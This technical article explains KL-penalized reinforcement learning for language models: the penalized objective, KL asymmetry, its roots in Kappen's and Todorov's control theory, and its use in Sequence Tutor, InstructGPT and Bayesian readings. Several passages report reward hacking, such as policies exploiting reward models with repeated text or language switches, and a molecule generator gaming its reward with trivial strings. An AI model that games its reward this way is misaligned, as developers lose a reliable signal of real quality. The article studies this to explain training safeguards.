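# KL regularization and anchoring to the pretrained model in reinforcement learning of language models

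## Language models, reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

KL regularization is a penalty on how far a language model moves from an earlier version of itself during training. Developers apply it during reinforcement learning, the stage in which the model writes responses, a scoring procedure grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Anchoring is the general name for methods that keep a model near a fixed earlier one, including KL regularization and mixing pretraining text back into the training.

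As of 2026, most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback use the KL penalty as their regularizer, according to Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The penalty is becoming less common in training for reasoning and tool use. In *Lecture 10* of the accompanying course, Lambert lists recipes from several laboratories that omit it.

### From predicting text to earning reward

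A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software produces text by sampling, which means drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, appending it and running the model again. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

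Pretraining adjusts the model, over trillions of tokens of existing text, to raise the probability of the token that comes next. The resulting base model continues text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gives an example. Given a French prompt requesting a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, OpenAI's GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, which is a plausible continuation of a page that begins with one. InstructGPT, the version the researchers had trained further, began the story.

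Developers usually start by training the base model further with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with good answers, about 13,000 training prompts for InstructGPT, and train the model on them with the same next-token objective as in pretraining.

Reinforcement learning does without the model answers. The model writes its own responses and receives a number for each, the reward. In this role the model goes by the name of policy: a rule that gives a probability to each next token. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with parameters $\theta$. The basic update, the policy gradient, moves the parameters in the direction

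$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

The first factor, the advantage $A$, is the reward minus a baseline, typically an estimate of the average reward on that prompt. The second factor is the change in parameters that makes response $y$ more likely. The update therefore makes responses that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely. Subtracting the baseline reduces the noise in the update without changing its expected value.

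Nothing in this expression refers to the base model. Pretraining supplies the starting point, and from there the reward alone sets the direction.

### Learned and verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a trained model. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, then fitted a reward model so that the difference between two responses' scores gives the log-odds that a labeler prefers one to the other. They trained the policy on this model's scores instead of having people grade each response. Labelers preferred the outputs of the resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion.

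A reward model only estimates what people like. When the same researchers tested reward models on labelers whose comparisons were not used in training, the models predicted the preferred response 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for labelers in the training set. Some of the shortfall presumably comes from disagreement among the labelers. But an algorithm that searches hard for high scores will also find responses that the reward model scores too highly. Lambert's examples include repeated text, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters. Earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

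A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the response, either by comparing the final answer to a math problem with the known answer or by running generated code against its tests. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a method that keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a function that returns a fixed positive score for a correct response and zero otherwise. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero on rule-based rewards of this type. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) reports that DeepSeek avoided learned reward models because of the risk of reward hacking.

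A main reason for the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to where it began, is that a learned reward may be unreliable. This reason is weaker when a program can check the answer.

### PPO and GRPO

Two algorithms recur in the literature. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of them, PPO, and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO samples a batch of behavior from the current policy, then updates the policy in several passes over that batch. Its clipped objective removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a set fraction. In RLHF, PPO usually also trains a second network, the critic or value model, whose estimate of the expected reward serves as the baseline.

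*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does not use a critic. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the critic is typically as large as the policy. For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses (64 in the original work) and uses their mean reward as the baseline. A response's advantage is its reward minus that mean, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and every token in the response is assigned that same advantage.

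If one of four responses in a group is correct, and correct answers receive a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct response then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong response has an advantage of −0.58. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, the advantages are zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. GRPO does not require verifiable rewards, although people often associate it with them because of DeepSeek's reasoning models. *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model.

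### KL divergence

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \| Q)$ is the average, over outcomes drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each outcome is under $P$ than under $Q$. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Practitioners loosely call it "KL distance", but it is not a true distance because its value can change when $P$ and $Q$ are swapped.

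A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show the asymmetry. Let $P=(0.9,\,0.1)$ and $Q=(0.5,\,0.5)$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.5}=0.529-0.161=0.368,$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.1}=-0.294+0.805=0.511.$$

Let $P$ be the policy and $Q$ the reference model, the frozen model from which the penalty measures distance. The reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(P \| Q)$, is an average over text sampled from the policy, while the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(Q \| P)$, is an average over text sampled from the reference model.

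The gap between forward and reverse KL widens as a token's probability approaches zero in either distribution. If the policy never produced the second token, the reverse KL would rise only to ln 2, or 0.693 nats, while the forward KL would be infinite, because the reference still produces that token half the time. If instead the reference never produced the token but the policy did, the reverse KL would be infinite. Penalizing reverse KL therefore discourages the policy only mildly from dropping some of the reference's outputs, but strongly from producing outputs that the reference almost never produces.

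Reverse KL penalizes a policy only mildly for dropping some of the reference's responses. If the policy keeps the others in their original proportions, its reverse KL is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the total probability the reference gives to the responses the policy keeps. Restricting a model to responses that together make up one in a thousand of the reference's samples gives a reverse KL of about 6.9 nats.

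Wang and colleagues show that maximizing the likelihood of the training text, as pretraining does, is equivalent to minimizing KL(data‖model). This divergence is large when the model gives low probability to text that is common in the data. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning runs in the opposite direction, with the policy as the first argument.

### From tokens to whole responses

A response is a sequence of tokens, and its probability is a product, so the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities is a sum:

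$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the prefix, everything in the response before token $t$. Average both sides over responses from the policy. The left side becomes the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses. On the right, hold each prefix fixed and average over the next token; by definition that inner average is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that prefix. Hence

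$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

or, as Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, put it, the sequence-level divergence is the expected sum of the token-level ones. Responses of different lengths raise no difficulty, since *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) handles them by counting the end-of-sequence marker as one more token in the vocabulary.

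The prefixes in this sum come from the policy because the policy is the first distribution in the divergence. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) points out that the first distribution determines which model generates the prefixes. In practice, a reverse KL penalty measures changes in behavior only in contexts that the policy reaches on the training prompts.

Small per-token differences also add up over a long response. If a response has 1,000 tokens and an average divergence of 0.01 nats per token, its total KL is 10 nats. A typical response is then about 22,000 times more likely under the policy than under the reference, although hardly any single token would look unusual. A reported KL figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a total or a per-token average.

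### The penalized objective

With these pieces the objective fits on one line:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Training aims to maximize the expected reward minus β times the reverse KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. Ouyang and colleagues included the KL term to limit over-optimization of the reward model. Tang and Munos mention another purpose, to keep the policy's samples diverse.

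Because the KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, the objective amounts to replacing each response's reward with $r(x,y)-\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. For example, suppose β = 0.1 and a correct answer has a reward of 1. If that answer is twenty times as likely under the policy as under the reference, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.30, which leaves a reward of 0.70. A response that is less likely under the policy than under the reference gets a small bonus, but the average penalty over the policy's own responses is never negative.

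When β is large, the KL penalty for even a slight departure from the reference model exceeds the reward it could bring, so the policy barely changes. The policy has more freedom when β is small, because almost any gain in reward outweighs the penalty. It can then concentrate on the highest-scoring responses, including those that score highly by mistake. At β = 0 there is no penalty. For any positive β, the optimal policy can be written exactly as the reference policy reweighted toward high-reward responses, but a training run can end far from that optimum.

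β matters only relative to the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, for example, but its advantages are in units of the group's standard deviation, so this value is not directly comparable to a β used with raw scores.

The reference model is usually the checkpoint at which reinforcement learning begins, which is often not the base model. For InstructGPT, it was the model after supervised fine-tuning. The starting checkpoint is the pretrained model itself only when developers apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. "Anchoring to the pretrained model" therefore often means anchoring to a model derived from it.

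How much the KL penalty matters depends on three questions. The first is whether anchoring keeps a model predictor-like, meaning that it models what text would come next and does not choose its outputs for their consequences. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives some theoretical reason to hope so, because it interprets KL-penalized training as a form of Bayesian inference that starts from the pretrained model. But the penalty limits a statistical quantity, and a model could have a low KL divergence from the pretrained model and still be a different kind of system. The second question is what happens when developers weaken or remove the penalty: how far the policy moves, whether it hacks its reward more, and whether it loses earlier safety training. The third is whether anchoring lasts as training runs lengthen from hundreds of updates to many thousands.

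## KL control before language models, and how it reached them

The penalized objective predates language models. It comes from stochastic optimal control, the branch of mathematics concerned with the best way to steer a system that also moves at random, such as a robot arm or a boat in a current. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) traces it from the control theorists Hilbert Kappen and Emanuel Todorov to the researchers who brought it to language models in 2019. Kappen and Todorov wanted equations they could solve and had no pretrained model to protect.

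### Kappen's path integrals

A controller that plans ahead needs to know the cost-to-go, which is the expected total cost from a given state onward if it acts optimally from there. When the system is noisy, the cost-to-go satisfies a nonlinear partial differential equation. Solving that equation on a grid becomes hopeless as the number of dimensions grows. Kappen (2005), in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, found a class of problems that escapes this. The state moves according to

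$$dx=\big(b(x,t)+u\big)\,dt+d\xi,$$

where $b$ is the drift the system has anyway, $u$ is the control and $d\xi$ is random noise. The controller pays for the places the system visits, and also pays an effort cost that grows with the square of $u$. Kappen assumed that effort is expensive in directions with little noise and cheap in directions with a lot of it, so that effort cost times noise variance is one number, λ. If $J$ is the cost-to-go, the substitution $J=-\lambda\log\psi$ then makes the equation linear.

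The new function ψ is the average of $\exp(-\text{cost}/\lambda)$ over the random paths the system takes without control, where the cost of a path is the sum of the state costs along it. An engineer can therefore estimate ψ by simulating many uncontrolled runs. The best control at the present moment is a weighted average of the random kicks at the start of those paths, giving more weight to paths with lower costs.

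In one of Kappen's examples, a particle drifts toward a wall with two slits, and the controller is penalized for steering but not for movement caused by noise. While the wall is far away, the optimal controller steers between the slits, because noise alone will probably carry the particle to one of them. It steers toward one slit only when little time remains.

### Todorov's linearly solvable problems

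Todorov (2006), in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, did the same for systems with a finite set of states, and here the KL divergence appears openly. Left alone, the system jumps from state $x$ to state $x'$ with probability $p(x'|x)$. These are the passive dynamics. The controller does not choose among actions such as "left" and "right". It picks a new set of transition probabilities $u(x'|x)$ directly, and at each step it pays

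$$q(x)+\mathrm{KL}\big(u(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p(\cdot|x)\big),$$

a cost $q$ for being in the state plus a charge for departing from the passive dynamics. Wherever $p$ is zero, $u$ must be zero too, so the controller cannot jump straight to the goal.

Todorov interprets the KL penalty as an expected payment. Before each step, the controller sets a price of $\log(u/p)$ for every possible next state, then pays the price of the state that occurs. The price is negative for states the controller has made less likely, so it receives money when one of them occurs. The KL divergence is the controller's expected payment at each step.

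The derivation is short. Let $v(x)$ be the cost-to-go. By the usual argument of dynamic programming, it equals the cost now plus the expected cost-to-go at the next state, minimized over $u$:

$$v(x)=q(x)+\min_u\sum_{x'}u(x'|x)\left[\log\frac{u(x'|x)}{p(x'|x)}+v(x')\right].$$

Define $z(x)=\exp(-v(x))$, which Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, calls the desirability function because it is large where the remaining cost is small. The bracket becomes $\log\big(u/(p\,z)\big)$. This looks like the inside of a KL divergence, except that the numbers $p(x'|x)z(x')$ do not sum to one. Let $G(x)=\sum_{x'}p(x'|x)z(x')$ be their sum, and divide by it:

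$$v(x)=q(x)-\log G(x)+\min_u\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(u(\cdot|x)\,\Big\|\,\frac{p(\cdot|x)\,z(\cdot)}{G(x)}\right).$$

A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions are equal. The optimal control is therefore

$$u^*(x'|x)=\frac{p(x'|x)\,z(x')}{G(x)},$$

and what remains, after exponentiating both sides, is

$$z(x)=e^{-q(x)}\sum_{x'}p(x'|x)\,z(x').$$

The equation no longer contains a minimization and is linear in $z$, so standard linear algebra solves it. On a map of 190,914 internet routers, Todorov's method recovered the shortest path lengths about five times faster than dynamic programming.

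His smallest example is a coin toss in which heads has a cost of 1, tails has a cost of 0, and the passive dynamics are a fair toss. The optimal controller biases the coin so that heads comes up 27% of the time, since $e^{-1}/(1+e^{-1})=0.27$. Ruling out heads altogether would incur a KL cost of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is more than the expected cost of 0.5 from leaving the coin fair.

Repeatedly substituting the linear equation into itself recovers Kappen's result that $z(x)$ is the average of $\exp(-\text{total state cost})$ over paths that follow the passive dynamics. The two theories also have the same control cost. Over a short interval $h$, Kappen's controlled and uncontrolled systems take Gaussian steps with the same spread and different means. Todorov showed that the KL divergence between those steps is $h\|u\|^2/2\sigma^2$, where $u$ is the control and $\sigma$ is the noise amplitude,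 so the squared-effort term that engineers had long used in their cost functions was already a KL divergence.

### The same equation for text

To carry this over to a language model, take the prefix as the state and the next token as the move. The passive dynamics are the base model's own next-token probabilities, or more generally those of the reference model. Text that nobody steers is text the base model samples. The reward arrives when the response is complete, so the state cost is $-r(y)/\beta$ there and zero at every earlier prefix. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* makes the same change of sign, with a "default policy" for the passive dynamics and a coefficient λ where language-model papers write β. The desirability of a prefix $s$ is then

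$$z(s)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big],$$

the average of exp(reward/β) over the ways the base model might finish. The optimal policy multiplies each next-token probability by the desirability of the prefix it leads to, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose responses are two tokens long, each token is *a* or *b*, and the reward is 1 if the second token is *b* and 0 otherwise. The base model starts with *a* 80% of the time. After *a* it writes *b* with probability 0.1, and after *b* it writes *b* with probability 0.6. Let β = 0.5, so that a rewarded response has weight $e^2=7.39$ and any other has weight 1. Working backward from the ends of the tree,

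$$z(a)=0.9+0.1\times7.39=1.64,\qquad z(b)=0.4+0.6\times7.39=4.83,$$

$$z(\text{start})=0.8\times1.64+0.2\times4.83=2.28.$$

The optimal policy chooses *b* as the first token with probability 0.2 × 4.83 / 2.28 = 0.42, up from 0.2. The first token itself earns no reward, so the entire increase comes from what is likely to follow it.

| Response | Reward | Base model | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
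| *aa* | 0 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| *ab* | 1 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| *ba* | 0 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| *bb* | 1 | 0.12 | 0.39 |

The chance of a reward rises from 0.20 to 0.65, with a total KL of 0.47 nats. The two rewarded responses stay in their original ratio of three to two. In Bayesian terms, the base model is the prior and exp(reward/β) is the likelihood. A policy that produced only the rewarded responses, in the same ratio, would have a KL of 1.61 nats. Its penalized score would be 1 − 0.5 × 1.61 = 0.195, slightly below the base model's 0.20.

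### Control as inference

The Bayesian form follows from treating control as inference, and several groups built methods on it. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives each step an imaginary yes-or-no variable that means "this step was optimal". The probability of "yes" is exp(reward), with rewards scaled to be zero or negative. If every variable is assumed to be "yes", the probability of each path is proportional to its prior probability times the exponential of its total reward. Planning then becomes an inference problem, which can be tackled with approximate inference methods from statistics.

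The equivalence is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes. If outcomes are random, conditioning on success also conditions on good luck, and Levine shows that the resulting agent takes extreme risks whenever some lucky outcome would yield a high reward. A language model writing a response avoids this problem because appending a token always produces the expected prefix, but an agent that calls tools with unpredictable results is still exposed to it.

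Every version needs a prior over actions, and the choices were simple. Levine uses a uniform prior. The KL divergence from a uniform distribution is a constant minus the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, so penalizing the divergence rewards randomness. Levine credits this method, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, to Ziebart (2010). *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) instead uses the system's uncontrolled motion as the prior. In its block-stacking puzzle, that means moving blocks at random within the rules. The paper shows that the total cost of control over a trajectory is a single KL divergence from the uncontrolled motion reweighted by exp(−cost).

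Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010), in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, start with an arbitrary policy as the prior and replace it with the new policy after each round of optimization. They prove that the expected cost keeps falling. This moving prior limits each step but does not hold the policy near its starting point.

None of these priors was worth keeping for its own sake. The theorists needed the KL term to make their problems tractable. Rawlik and colleagues found that when they required a deterministic policy, their KL problem was as hard as the original control problem. For text, a uniform prior would be useless as an anchor, since it makes every word equally likely.

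### Melodies, molecules and chat

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used a trained model as the prior. They trained a small recurrent network to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs, froze one copy, and used reinforcement learning to improve another. The reward came from textbook rules of melody, such as staying in key and not repeating a note too often. The objective was expected reward divided by a constant $c$, minus the KL divergence from the frozen copy. This is the RLHF objective, with $c$ in the role of β.

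They compared it with a simpler scheme that only adds the frozen model's log-probability to the reward. The KL penalty also includes an entropy term, which rewards randomness. Without that term, the best policy always plays the single highest-valued note.

The frozen network repeated itself too much, with 63% of its notes belonging to overlong repetitions. Reinforcement learning brought that close to zero in every variant. To see what the prior contributed, the researchers also trained a model on the music rules alone. Its notes ended up with an average log-probability of −3.65 under the frozen network, or about 1 in 38, so the network, which had been trained on songs, predicted them no better than a uniform guess among the 38 possible actions. The three variants that used the prior all stayed closer to the frozen network over three million training steps, and listeners preferred each of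 them to that network. The listening test left out the rules-only model, so its results don't show how much of the improvement came from the prior.

A KL penalty gives little protection against a reward exploit that is already probable under the reference model. This weakness appeared in a second experiment, on strings that encode molecules. During development, the model exploited the reward with the one-letter molecule "N" and with long chains of carbon, so Jaques and colleagues added penalties by hand to stop it. The final model wrote valid molecules more often than the reference model (35.8% against 30.3%), but the molecules were simple and carbon-heavy, and their drug-likeness score fell from 0.68 to 0.42. Jaques and colleagues explain that simple strings score well on several parts of the reward and that carbon is very likely under the reference model.

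Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) next applied KL control to conversation in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They used a dialogue model with a 20,000-word vocabulary as the prior and trained chatbots on a fixed log of 14,232 exchanges with people. Rewards included cheerful replies from the user, longer conversations, laughter and questions asked by the bot. Their algorithm, Q-learning, estimates the value of each possible word and favors the highest estimate, which is often the one with the largest error. A bot learning from a fixed log can't try the word out and discover the error.

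Without the penalty, the bot asked a question every turn and always filled its 30-token limit, with phrases like "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, it wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful. Human raters gave the penalized bots 2.3 to 2.6 out of 7 for quality, against about 1.9 for the bot trained without the penalty. According to a footnote, the penalized bots drew warmer reactions from users than the prior itself did, but no better quality ratings. The researchers attribute this to the rewards, which captured only part of what makes a good conversation. These results suggest that the penalty kept reinforcement learning from ruining the model, but that improving its quality required a better reward.

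### Preferences, summaries and InstructGPT

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) next used the KL penalty with a learned reward. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, they trained OpenAI's GPT-2 against a reward model fitted to people's choices between samples. They subtracted the KL penalty, measured relative to the model before reinforcement learning, ρ, from the reward model's score. For some tasks they asked people only whether a continuation was upbeat or vividly descriptive, and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. In a test with an automatic sentiment score as the reward, policies that moved further from ρ scored higher but produced less natural text.

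Since the effect of β depends on the reward, it is hard to choose in advance. Ziegler and colleagues therefore offered a second option, which is to choose the KL divergence and let β adjust. After each batch of training, a controller compares the measured divergence with the target:

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t).$$

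With a target of 10 nats and a measured KL of 15, the relative error is 0.5, which the clip cuts to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. At 9 nats, β falls by 1%. These small corrections compound, and a hundred in a row at the upper limit multiply β by about seven. Because β falls when the KL is below the target, the policy is then freer to move away from the pretrained model, so the controller pushes the KL toward the target from both sides.

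In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) went back to a fixed β and measured the divergence from a model they had already fine-tuned on human-written summaries. They wanted the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and to keep its summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on. When they weakened the penalty enough, the reward model's scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less.

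InstructGPT kept this arrangement, with a penalty at every token, and ran into a different problem. After reinforcement learning, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues responded by mixing pretraining into the reinforcement learning. They added a third term to the penalized objective,

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(w)\big],$$

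so that each update also made the model slightly better at predicting ordinary text $w$ from the pretraining data, with γ setting the weight.

The pretraining term preserved the base model's broader abilities better than a stronger KL penalty did. Some values of γ reversed the losses on two reading-comprehension tests, SQuAD and DROP, with little reduction in reward. Raising β, even to a hundred times its usual value, never fully reversed them and sharply reduced the reward. Replacing the fine-tuned reference model with GPT-3 itself gave similar results. The pretraining term probably worked better because it also covers material that the training prompts, and therefore the KL penalty, do not.

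### An approximate solution and a learned prior

The objective and the form of its optimum, the reference distribution times exp(reward/β), carried over from control theory almost unchanged, but the optimum can no longer be computed exactly. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens, too many to sum over to find the normalizing constant $z$. The KL divergence between two models' whole responses cannot be computed exactly either, as Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comedy of Estimators*, so training relies on estimates from samples. Exact solutions already took a lot of memory in control theory. Kappen and colleagues needed about 15 gigabytes for a problem of stacking four blocks on six positions within 11 steps.

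Sampling from the base model gives an unbiased estimate of $z$, but fails when good responses are rare. Kappen had the same difficulty with a version of his slit problem, where the estimated cost-to-go was still off by as much as 6 in places after 100,000 simulated paths, because most paths hit the wall. In RLHF, the closest equivalent to $z$ is PPO's critic. When the penalty is part of the reward, the critic's correct value under the optimal policy is exactly β log $z$. Todorov's equation gives this optimal value directly, whereas during training the critic estimates the value of the current policy and has to be relearned as the policy changes.

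The prior also represents something different in language models. In a control problem, the passive dynamics are facts about the system. A transition with probability zero is physically impossible, and effort uses real energy. A language model's probabilities are estimates learned from text. A response with a very low probability may be a mistake or a correct proof of a kind rare in the training data, and the penalty is the same for both. The penalty also helps preserve the reference model's faults along with its knowledge. One variant of Sequence Tutor kept producing runs of repeated notes, which Jaques and colleagues attributed to the high probability the frozen network gave to repetition.

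## The distribution a KL-penalized objective aims at

For any positive β, exactly one distribution over responses, called the target distribution, maximizes the penalized objective. Some effects that look like accidents of training, such as a loss of variety in the answers, can be properties of the target, while others arise because the policy never reaches it.

Consider a prompt with three possible completions. The reference model writes A with probability 0.90, B with probability 0.09 and C with probability 0.01. A is wrong and has a reward of 0. B and C are correct and have a reward of 1.

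### Deriving the optimum

For a fixed prompt, define

$$p_\beta(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It is the desirability of the empty response, $z(\text{start})$ in the control notation. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y)=\beta\log\big(p_\beta(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)+\beta\log Z$. Put this into the penalized objective and the reference probabilities cancel:

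$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_\beta).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, so maximizing $J$ is the same as minimizing the reverse KL from the policy to the target $p_\beta$, which is zero only when the two are equal. This KL differs from the one in the penalty, which measures the policy's distance from the reference. Training doesn't require the value of $Z$, because $Z$ does not depend on the policy and so contributes no gradient.

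Dymetman points out that the equivalence also holds within any restricted set of policies. If a model cannot represent $p_\beta$, perfect training would still bring it to the policy with the smallest reverse KL to $p_\beta$ among those it can represent.

At β = 0.5, each correct completion's weight grows by a factor of $e^2=7.39$ and A's weight stays the same. After rescaling by $Z=1.639$, the target gives A 0.549, B 0.406 and C 0.045. Its score is $0.5\ln 1.639=0.247$, higher than that of any other policy. The reference scores 0.100. A policy that always wrote B would score −0.204, because its penalty of 1.204 (β times a KL of 2.41 nats) exceeds its reward of 1.

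| β | A | B | C | Chance of reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.768 | 0.209 | 0.023 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.549 | 0.406 | 0.045 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.057 | 0.849 | 0.094 | 0.94 | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |
| Limit as β → 0 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 1 | 2.30 |

As β shrinks, the target approaches the reference model conditioned on success, which is the distribution left after discarding the reference's wrong samples. The target's KL divergence from the reference approaches ln 10, or 2.30 nats, because the reference succeeds one time in ten. B is nine times as likely as C in every row.

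### Distribution collapse and the Bayesian reading

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that reward maximization alone is the wrong objective for a language model. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the sequence with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. The paper calls this "distribution collapse". Neither better exploration nor a better reward prevents it. Even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly could lead to a model that answers every request for a poem with the same excellent poem, which users would not want.

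They accept that a user who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the single best output, but they argue that the rest of the distribution is still useful. It reflects the model's uncertainty, and methods that sample many answers and look for agreement often do better than choosing the single most likely answer.

On their account, the penalty turns the problem into Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and $p_\beta$ as the posterior. In the example, imagine a test that every correct completion passes and a wrong one passes with probability $e^{-1/\beta}$, which is 0.135 at β = 0.5. Someone who learns only that a sample from the reference passed the test should give A a probability of

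$$\frac{0.9\times0.135}{0.9\times0.135+0.1}=0.549,$$

exactly as in the target. Lowering β makes the test stricter. In the limit no wrong answer passes, and the posterior is the reference conditioned on success.

This reading separates what Korbak and colleagues call modeling, which is choosing the target distribution, from inference, which is producing samples from it. Exponentiating a reward is one way to choose the target. For a chatbot that must never curse, a developer could instead give every response containing a curse word zero probability and keep the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty performs variational inference, which searches a family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior. Rejection sampling requires no training. In the example, it draws responses from the reference and discards those that fail the imaginary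 test, which takes about 4.5 draws per accepted response.

Separating the target distribution from the training meant to reach it helps diagnose failures. A model may behave badly because its target is wrong or because training did not reach a good target, and these problems have different remedies.

Korbak and colleagues go further and suggest that reinforcement learning itself contributes little. They argue that reward maximization without the KL term degenerates, while methods outside reinforcement learning that minimize divergence from a target distribution work about as well as RLHF. The claim about degeneration was based on tasks such as translation, dialogue and story generation, and it looks weaker now that several laboratories train reasoning models without a KL penalty.

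They also concede that the Bayesian account has limits. Conditioning on a reward model's scores also conditions on its errors, and the account gives little guidance on choosing β. It also did not explain Bai and colleagues' finding that expected reward in RLHF rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training.

Close to the reference, the targets' gain in expected reward does grow as the square root of the KL. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference, then for large $\beta$ the gain is about $\sigma^2/\beta$ and the KL is about $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so the gain is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. This does not explain why policies partway through training should follow the same law.

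Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, distinguishes two claims. The weaker claim is that RLHF implements conditioning "in the limit", since the optimum of its objective is a posterior. The stronger claim, which the thesis attributes to Hubinger and colleagues, is that the policies people actually train are best understood as conditioned versions of the base model. The derivation above supports only the weaker claim.

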